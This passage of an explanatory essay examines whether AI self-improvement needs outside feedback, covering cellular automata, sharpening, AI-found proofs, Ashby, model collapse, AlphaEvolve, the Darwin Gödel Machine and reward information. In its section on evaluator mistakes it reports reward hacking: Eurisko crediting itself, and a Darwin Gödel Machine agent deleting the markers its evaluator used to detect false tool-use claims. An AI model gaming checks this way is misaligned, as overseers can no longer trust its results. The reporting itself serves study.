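This method is crude. A more rigorous one, in which a student network learns from samples produced by a teacher network, is two to ten times slower and typically gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods give mostly similar rankings of which data contain more structure, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute amounts.

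### Structure from simple rules

The experiments that bear most directly on closed systems use cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all update together in steps. Each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule is a table of eight bits, and there are 256 rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models of various sizes to predict the last row from the first.

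Under rule 15 the pattern repeats, and the models soon predicted it perfectly, so they had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as the models got more computing power, which is the sign of high epiplexity. Rule 30 differs from each of the others in only two of its eight bits, and generating the data took the same work in all three cases. So the same amount of computation can produce structure worth learning, noise, or a trivial pattern, and a system that teaches itself this way has to choose its computations well.

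Another experiment with rule 54 varied the learner's computing power. Some models had to predict the row 64 steps later directly, while others wrote out an intermediate row every four steps. With little computing power, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose as their computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning about the larger patterns that travel along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had found the simple rule and were just applying it. A learner without enough computing power to simulate the rule has to learn more concepts than one that can simulate it.

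The same reasoning applies to Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce blocks that stay still, "gliders" that move across the grid and "guns" that fire gliders. An observer who cannot run the rules far enough ahead can still predict a good deal by learning the types of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but they did not measure it and have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

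Learners may even have to perform computations that the process behind their data never did. The writer of a murder mystery can pick the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name in the last chapter has to reason from the clues to the murderer. In the automaton version, the program that made the data only ran rule 30 forwards, for four steps, and the experimenters hid up to five cells of the starting row. The models learned to work out what the hidden cells could have been, and the computing power they needed rose exponentially with the number hidden.

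Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a large amount need not help with any particular task. In their chess experiment, they trained models on records of human games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. The second format is harder to predict and produced higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks, the models from the harder format were clearly better at judging which side had the better position, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

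### Sharpening

A language model can judge its own answers even when no fixed rules determine what counts as good, as with an essay. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it rates most highly. The rating can simply be the probability that the model gives to the whole response.

A model has to be trained to give the answers it already rates highest because it writes one word at a time, and the most likely next word does not always lead to the most likely response. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 20%. After "No" there is only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 40%. A model that always picks the more likely word will say "Yes", although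 its most likely response starts with "No". With tens of thousands of possible words at every step, finding the highest-rated response can take an enormous search. The paper calls what the model has but cannot easily produce "hidden knowledge". Training on the results of such searches lets the model produce them immediately, much as AlphaZero's training did with the results of its searches.

One limit on sharpening is that the model has to produce a good response before it can prefer it. A response with probability *q* appears at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. To have a 95% chance of producing a particular response, the model needs about 300 attempts if it gives that response one time in a hundred, and about three billion if it gives it one time in a billion.

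The other limit is that sharpening helps only when the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, with the other 60% spread evenly over ten different mistakes. The correct answer is its most likely one, so perfect sharpening raises its accuracy from 40% to 100% without adding any new facts. If the model instead makes the same mistake half the time and is right only 20% of the time, perfect sharpening lowers its accuracy to zero and makes it more confident than before.

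*Self-Improvement in Language Models* says that nobody could have known in advance whether a model's ratings of its own answers would track their quality, and takes the success of several earlier self-training methods as strong evidence that they often do. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments eventually got worse, which suggests that the gains run out. AlphaZero could keep improving for much longer because the result of each game, determined by the rules of chess, corrected its judgement. A model has no such correction when it is the only judge of its answers.

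### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics now provides good evidence that deduction alone can yield as much outside board games as within them. For years this was reasonable to doubt, because board games are small worlds. In the 3-SAT problem, there are *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and the task is to tell whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Faster methods existed, but most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time any method needs must grow exponentially with *n*.

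Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough problems the exponent falls below a tenth of *n*, then below a hundredth, and so on. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core of this method on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a hundred long books. Anthropic's researchers then helped with the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar result.

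This was one of many results. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had released 372, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and said the proof contained a "completely new bizarre code" of a kind that nobody had been using. A proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's models, came on 20 November. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

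All these theorems follow from axioms that fit on a page or two, yet people had looked for some of them for decades.

Some cases also show fairly directly that computation made the difference. When an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to try the Riemann Hypothesis, it first tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Asked to try again, the same model coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound concerning the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. Anthropic reports that the two sessions used 31 million tokens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, describes something similar across models. After OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems, other people gave the same problems to other models, and some of those could solve them too. He calls this a "mathematical proofs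 overhang", meaning that models could already have found the proofs but nobody had asked them to. The comparison slightly favors the other models, because the people who gave them the problems already knew that answers existed.

However, the models had first learned from human texts, including a great deal of mathematics, and the 3-SAT paper cites 92 earlier works. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes a mathematician who recognised very similar ideas, uncredited, in the existing literature. A sharper dispute arose over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company used roughly 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had taken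 its approach from research that he and a colleague were doing. So the results are good evidence of how much a system can deduce from the mathematics people have already written, but much weaker evidence of what it could deduce from the axioms alone.

A model that proves a theorem has made a discovery, but it has not yet improved itself. The proof is in its context, and its weights are unchanged, as AlphaZero's are after a search and before any training. If its developers later train it on its proofs, it may become a better mathematician, and neither the proofs nor the training requires new observations.

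### Facts that could have been otherwise

A new drug for high blood pressure may work, do nothing or damage the liver. The laws of physics and a complete description of a patient's body would determine which happens, but nobody has such a description, and many of its details would be accidents of evolution or of that patient's life. A system that has read all of biochemistry can rule out many possibilities and might well predict the outcome better than any doctor. But if its information is consistent with more than one outcome, somebody has to give the drug to patients and record what happens.

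The layout of an office building is a simpler case. A robot could practise in a million simulated offices and learn that toilets tend to be near lifts and that staircases run straight up. It would then need fewer glances to find its way around a real office. But it can't learn from simulations which of the 40 doors on the third floor leads to the server room, so it has to go and look.

AlphaZero could learn chess through self-play alone because the rules define the game completely. If its programmers had mistakenly let the knight move one square too far, the program would have become superhuman at the wrong game, and no amount of self-play would have exposed the mistake. A simulated patient is also a set of rules that people wrote down, and it certainly contains mistakes. A system that practises on simulated patients will get better at treating them, but finding the simulation's mistakes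 requires real patients.

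## How outside feedback turns trial and error into improvement

A system that observes real patients improves only if it can turn the results into useful changes. The simplest way is trial and error, which needs a source of variation to supply candidates, an evaluator to decide which are good, and a memory to keep the good ones. A cook who wants better bread might roll dice each day to set the amount of salt, ask the family how they like the loaf, and write down the amounts they praise. The dice are unrelated to the family's tastes, so the cook learns about those tastes only from the family's answers.

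### Ashby's chess player

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) used this mechanism to answer a version of the objection in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* If a designer writes every rule of play into a machine, the machine seems unable to exceed the designer's own understanding of chess. Ashby proposed letting the machine draw rules at random, for instance from the unpredictable clicks of a Geiger counter, and keep the ones that win. Some of these rules may be better than anything the designer would have thought of, and nobody has to understand why they work.

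Ashby also discussed the idea at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics, where the engineer Julian Bigelow objected that noise adds no information. Bigelow was right about the noise. Let X stand for which rules win at chess, V for the random numbers and F for the results of the games. Then

I(X; V, F) = I(X; V) + I(X; F | V).

The first term on the right is zero, because a Geiger counter has no connection with chess. The second is usually positive, because the results show which of the random rules are any good. If the counter supplies eight rules and each is equally likely to be the best, finding out which is best provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

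We can check this by swapping the parts. A printed table of random numbers would work as well as the Geiger counter. Ashby had used such a table in the homeostat, a machine with four needles. When the needles moved away from their central positions, the machine tried new settings from a table of about 300,000 random combinations until one brought them back. But if coin tosses replaced the game results, the chess machine would be as likely to keep bad rules as good ones.

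Ashby developed the argument in a later essay, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which appears with the chess paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He argued that producing ideas is easy. He calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child's doodles might contain the same equation, but they could just as easily contain a false version that ends in 2. When the child learns mathematics, he becomes "not more but less productive" because he is now selective.

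Ashby answered the objection that a machine selects only what its designer built it to select by arguing that a small selection can set off a much larger one. A man who decides which of two plumbers to telephone makes a one-bit selection, and the secretary who then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection. Similarly, a designer who specifies only that the machine should win at chess leaves it to select among a vast number of ways of playing. Each "accept" or "reject" the machine receives along the way gives it a calculable amount of information. The introduction to the chess paper concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its human designer together with the environment.

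Blind trial and error can be hopelessly slow. A problem with a thousand settings, each with a hundred possible values, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If the evaluator can judge each setting separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one per second they take a little over a day. Ashby thought many practical problems could be at least partly split up this way, but he had no proof.

### Checkers, AM and Eurisko

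Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon built a program of roughly the kind Ashby had in mind, which he described in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program scored a position by multiplying each of several features, such as how freely the pieces could move, by a weight and adding the results. One copy of the program kept adjusting its weights while it played against another copy whose weights stayed the same. If the first copy won, the second took over its weights. If the first copy lost several times, the program changed that copy's weights drastically. After eight or ten hours of play, the program was better than Samuel.

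Samuel had supplied the list of features, so the program could learn how much weight to give each one but could not invent another. It adjusted these weights mostly by comparing its valuation of a position with its valuation of positions a few moves later, and a program can make the two match perfectly by giving every position the same value. Samuel fixed the weight for having more pieces than the opponent, which made this less likely but still possible. He found that long sessions of self-play sometimes made the program worse. In a lecture that December, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener said that machines for chess and checkers rely on incomplete evaluations because nobody has a complete theory of either game, and that nobody has one for war or business either.

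Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1970s program that looked for mathematical concepts, was the first of the two discovery programs that later critics cited as failures. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules of thumb. AM altered the definitions of its concepts, rated the results by how interesting they were, and built on the highest-rated ones. It reached numbers, multiplication and primes, and then stopped making discoveries.

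Lenat first thought that rules of thumb for sets were unsuited to number theory, so he wrote Eurisko, which could also alter its rules of thumb. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown gave a deeper explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM's definitions were short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic, so a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. They argued that AM stalled because, as the definitions grew longer, small changes mostly produced nonsense, leaving few new concepts worth judging.

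AM's trouble probably also came partly from its evaluator, which rated discoveries by the program's own rules about what is interesting. Eurisko's best-known success came on a task with an outside test. Lenat had it design fleets for the war game Traveller and test them in simulated battles under the game's published rules. He won the national tournament with these fleets in 1981 and 1982, though he claimed about 60% of the credit for himself.

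### Training on one's own output

Suppose a language model writes a large body of text, and its developers train a successor to imitate that text. Zenil and colleagues show that nothing in this procedure points towards improvement. If the old model gives probabilities Q and the successor gives probabilities R, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's text and D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor departs from it. The loss is lowest when D is zero, which means that the two models are the same. Perfect training therefore changes nothing.

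Real training is worse than that, because the successor learns from only a finite sample. Suppose a model only names colours, and each successor copies the frequencies in 100 of its predecessor's answers. A colour with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and if it doesn't appear, no later generation will name it. The chance that two answers differ, a simple measure of diversity, shrinks by an average of 1% in each generation. About half of it is gone after 70 generations, and eventually the model names only one colour, determined by chance.

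In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of decay "model collapse". They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next one on its output, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

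Other researchers replied that developers do not normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the data in every generation and adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations when they replaced the data, but never rose above about 1.64 times its first-generation value when they kept the old data and added to it.

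Zenil and colleagues find that the share of real data can even shrink toward zero, if it shrinks slowly enough. In their model, each generation mixes a share α of the real distribution with the previous model's output, which multiplies the distance from the real distribution by 1 − α. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance still falls toward zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it falls only toward half its original value. These figures ignore sampling errors, which must also become small compared with the correction. Using real data this way can keep a model close to the data, but it does not push the model to become better than the data.

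Most self-training methods are designed to improve on imitation by selecting among the model's answers. Wang and colleagues tracked one such method for 15 rounds, and their models improved for a few rounds and then declined. The method uses two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. One copy writes mathematics problems, and the other answers each problem several times. The method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answering copy for giving it. The problem-writing copy gets the largest reward when about half of the answers agree.

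The researchers then tested the answering copy on 500 separate problems whose answers they knew. It got 41.6% right after round 2, 43.0% after round 4, 38.3% after round 8 and 28.9% after round 15. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% in round 4 to 55.6% in round 15, so it had lost solutions it used to find occasionally. The average number of different correct solutions it found for each problem nearly halved.

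Rewarding the most common answer is a form of sharpening, so it strengthens the model's common mistakes as well as its correct answers. The problems also stop being new. Wang and colleagues trained a very small model on each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was for it. The difference reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. In a version of the method that stopped training at about that point, adding outside problems similar to the ones the model had failed raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 53.6% to 55.7%.

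Performance under the other self-training methods in the comparison also rose, levelled off and fell. One of them, Absolute Zero, normally checks its answers by running code, so reliable checking may not prevent a decline once the model has nothing left to learn from the problems.

### Who judges the attempts

Zenil and colleagues distinguish improvement loops by where the judgement comes from. In a closed distributional loop, a model generates examples and its successor learns to match them. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but rules, a measurement or a test outside its control determine what counts as success. In the more demanding mechanism-seeking loop, the system forms an explicit hypothesis, works out what else would have to be true if the hypothesis were correct, and checks. Zenil and colleagues also note that language models can generate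 candidate solutions with very little effort, so the bottleneck is now judging them. Ashby had made much the same point about random sources such as kaleidoscopes and the entrails of sheep, which can supply plenty of candidates but can't select the good ones.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks evaluators by strength, from formal verifiers at the top down to a model's own assessment of its work. It finds that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger evaluators. It also cites a finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

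Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of the claim in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They call a system that works only on its own experience a "closed amplifier", which can bring out and rearrange its existing abilities but not create new ones. They write, "Every genuine gain requires information originating outside the loop."

MetaRSI can produce training examples from its past attempts, edit the instructions and tools around a language model, and retrain the model's weights. The model being improved carries out every step, including choosing what to change, without help from a stronger model. MetaRSI raised a small open model's average score on four tests of programming, science and mathematics by 10.9 points. Six leading models, whose weights it could not change, gained an average of 7.3 points on a test of command-line work. Two further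 rounds added 2.8 and 1.2 points, as one would expect if the system were running out of material to amplify.

However, MetaRSI wasn't a closed amplifier in these experiments, because it received feedback from test suites and answer keys on which attempts had succeeded. The results therefore cannot show how far it would have got without that feedback. The claim is also too strong if "gain" includes skill, since AlphaZero gained skill through self-play. It is correct for facts that could have been otherwise, such as a drug's side effects.

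AlphaZero is a closed system, but Zenil and colleagues would call its loop externally evaluated, because the rules of chess stayed the same whatever the network predicted. They also count checking proofs and running and timing programs as external evaluation. It therefore helps to ask separately whether an evaluator can reject the model's output and whether it supplies facts that nobody could have deduced.

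| Evaluator | Can it overrule the model? | Does it supply facts that nobody could have deduced? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most common answer | Only its less common answers | No |
| A second copy of the model that solves the problem afresh | Sometimes, but both copies tend to make the same mistakes | No |
| The rules of chess or a proof checker | Yes | No |
| Tests that people wrote for a program | Yes | Yes, about what those people want |
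| The running time of a program on a real chip | Yes | Yes, about that chip |
| A laboratory measurement | Yes | Yes |

Running code can save a system the work of deducing an answer, or it can give the system new information. Whether a program sorts a list correctly follows from its text and the rules of the language, so running it only saves the work of deduction. How many milliseconds the program takes depends on the hardware, and the system may have no other way to learn about that.

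Strong evaluators exist mostly for tasks that a computer can check. Of the 55 improvement loops that Tan and colleagues counted, 53 used executable tests, exact answers, simulations or the reproduction of a published result. One used a physical instrument and one used an expert's judgement. Language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about law, economics and history, but these fields have almost no such loops because nobody has an automatic way to tell, for example, a good legal argument from a bad one.

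### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that combines a language model's proposals with an outside evaluator. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The first version can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps:

1. It takes a program from its database, along with some other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
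2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for a change.
3. It applies the change and runs the new program through the scoring function, starting with easy tests so that it wastes little time on bad ones.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps programs that differ from one another, because the best program so far may be a dead end. The language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many suggestions quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. The models' weights never change during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, so AlphaEvolve keeps what it learns about a problem in the database.

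AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers, with four rows and four columns each. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which is where most of the savings come from. AlphaEvolve found its method by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

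Novikov and colleagues also tested the system with parts switched off. The results were worse when they gave the models the original program every time instead of the best ones found so far, so the memory helped beyond what repeated guessing could achieve. AlphaEvolve also did better with stronger language models, as Lenat's explanation of AM would predict, because a model that understands code can change a long program without turning it into nonsense.

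Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made the company's data centres more efficient, along with the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Davis noted in a review that nobody outside the company could study the system, but others soon built their own. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that prompts a language model for one change at a time and keeps only the best version so far. The script broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. A database of alternatives is evidently not always necessary, but an independent program still checked every packing.

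### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other purposes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same mechanism to its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

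The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and the code that lets it work on files. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of all earlier agents that can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins the archive. The most promising agents attempt 200 in total.

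The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mostly sensible engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

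Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the archive, so each agent built on the latest version. This version did worse because one bad change made every later improvement harder. With the archive, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. In another comparison, the first agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. Scores rose early, then levelled off, which suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements.

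The gains carried over to models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23% and 33%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, though it hadn't seen those tasks during the search. So the system had found better ways of programming and hadn't just adapted to one set of tests.

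The agents could not change the tests or the rules for choosing parents. Later systems have loosened or changed parts of this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes.

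### Learning the evaluator's mistakes

Trial and error finds whatever scores well, and a high score can come from a mistake in the evaluator. Suppose one candidate in a thousand exploits a bug that gives it a perfect score. A person who tries ten candidates will probably never notice the bug, but a system that tries 100,000 will find about a hundred that exploit it, rank them above the legitimate ones, and base its next attempts on them.

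In an early example, Lenat noticed that one of the new rules of thumb in his program Eurisko had reached almost the highest possible rating, but at first he could not see what it did. Eurisko gave credit to the rules behind each valuable discovery, so this rule got credit by searching for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

Something similar happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as a test program. Their evaluator, which the agents could not access, recognised real tool use by special markers that each agent's code wrote into its records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, which left the evaluator unable to detect false claims.

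Chance can also make an evaluator's scores misleading. Suppose 100 programs are equally good and each has an even chance of passing any given test. On a set of 50 tests, the luckiest program will typically pass about two-thirds. The top scorer is no better than the others, so its score will drop on new tests. Something similar may have happened in the Polyglot run, where the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent, which nobody had selected for its score, got about 14% on both.

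*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the same problem. Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The designs became more complicated as the search went on, but they improved less on separate test data than on the score AlphaEvolve was optimising. The researchers had to keep running small searches, finding out why the two scores differed, and correcting the setup. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. The search was automatic, but people still supplied more information about their goals each time they saw a result that scored well without being what they wanted.

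MetaRSI keeps its final tests, its scoring program and its rule for releasing new versions where no part of the system can edit them, and it uses the final tests only once. This prevents the kind of exploit that occurred with Eurisko's rule and makes it possible to measure how much of a gain was luck. These safeguards do not help if the tests reward the wrong thing, which Zenil and colleagues think is the main difficulty for improvement without a fixed goal. The rules of chess never need correcting, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar process may have to decide what to measure, build the instrument, and then find out whether a surprising reading comes from the process or the instrument. A system doing the same work would need feedback on its evaluator as well as on its attempts.

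## How much information an environment supplies, and how fast

A language model learning to program by reinforcement learning may write thousands of lines of code, run them against a test suite, and find out only whether they passed. If it passes with probability *p*, the result carries an average of

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, by the same formula as for a bent coin. A model that passes half the time gets one bit from each attempt. At a pass rate of 1% it gets about 0.08 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01. A model that passes 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits, because its results are just as predictable.

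Ordinary text supplies much more information. Pretraining shows the model which word came next, and a word the model gave probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compares the two kinds of training on the words "The sky is". An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000, so seeing "blue" provides about 16.6 bits. If the model instead had to guess the word and was told only whether it was right, each guess would provide an average of 0.0002 bits, about 90,000 times less.

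An attempt at a task also takes far more computation than predicting a word. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, says that text supplies at most 16 bits of information per token when pretraining begins, and about 3 bits for most of the run, once the model can predict much of the text. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, and perhaps a million on long software jobs. It then gets less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, or less than a millionth on the long jobs.

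Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information rewards supply over a whole training run, counting at most one bit per attempt. One of the company's own runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most about 660 kilobytes, which is less than most phone photos take up.

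### Why a few bits can change so much

Reinforcement learning has improved models at mathematics and programming despite these small totals, and a model can benefit from it while storing very little new information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how little is needed. The experiment froze a language model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 new numbers, which controlled the strength of fixed random changes throughout the network. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. After reinforcement learning, the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

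A course in mathematics would not fit into 208 bits, so the model must already have had most of the ability it showed after training. The rewards taught it which of its habits to rely on. Supervised training, in which a model imitates worked solutions, did much worse with so few numbers. On a set of school word problems, it raised the score from 76% to 83%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation gives a model no way to separate the words that matter from the rest, so it has to store them all, whereas in reinforcement learning only the features that matter correlate with the reward over many attempts.

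The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) also argues that rewards carry few bits but that all of them concern the task, while most of the bits in text concern something else. It concedes that reinforcement learning can therefore move a model only a few bits away from where pretraining left it, and could never teach a language from scratch. For example, the codes of a thousand four-digit locks contain about 13,300 bits, so a model would need at least that many pass/fail results to learn them, even if every result carried a full bit. A written list would provide the codes in a few thousand tokens.

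Since a pass/fail result carries the most information at a 50% pass rate, developers try to keep their models near that rate. The usual training method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if all of them pass or all of them fail. With eight attempts, the results are all the same less than 1% of the time at a pass rate of 50%, but 92% of the time at a pass rate of 1%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust the difficulty of each task. A model that mostly fails starts partway through one of its successful attempts, while a model that mostly passes has to continue from the opening of a failed one. On software tasks, a model with 14 billion weights matched the best score of ordinary training after 66 hours instead of 133, and a model with 32 billion weights did so after 173 hours instead of 268. Patel points out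 that self-play has a similar effect, because a player wins about half its games against an equal.

### Feedback in words

The environment can often supply more information about an attempt than whether it passed. A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes, while the limit for written comments rises with their length. Reducing a detailed result to a simple one discards information that further attempts can't recover. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to draw boxes around objects in photographs. For some, the reward was the exact overlap between their box and the correct one. For others, it showed only whether the overlap exceeded 50%. Both groups did equally well when the test required 50% overlap. At stricter levels the second group did worse, however many attempts it made, because its reward was the same for a barely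 acceptable box and a nearly perfect one.

Programs produce detailed feedback without anyone writing it. When one crashes, the computer may report a division by zero on line 73 and give the input that caused it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces this message to "fail". In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) put the message into the model's context. The same model then recalculates how probable each token of its failed program should have been, without writing a new program. The tokens that led to the crash usually become less probable. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives these revised probabilities without seeing the message.

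The researchers' main test used 131 recent programming-contest problems. A model with eight billion weights solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.8% after the new method. The new method reached 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts. In one variant, they averaged the revised probabilities into a single number per attempt, as coarse as an ordinary reward. This variant still beat ordinary training, so the content of the messages helped even without a more detailed signal.

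But some of the method's advantage comes from making better use of the same information. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was pass or fail, Hübotter and colleagues showed the model its own successful attempts alongside its failures. Average accuracy reached 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret its mistakes. Larger models gained the most and small ones gained little. One model with 1.5 billion weights did worse than with ordinary training.

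| What the model receives | Bits, at most | Tokens it processes first |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, early in pretraining | 16 | 1 |
| Next token, for most of pretraining | About 3 | 1 |
| Pass or fail, at a 50% pass rate | 1 | 10,000 or more |
| Pass or fail, at a 1% pass rate | 0.08 | 10,000 or more |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 | 10,000 or more |
| Error message of 30 tokens | About 90, at 3 bits a token | 10,000 or more |

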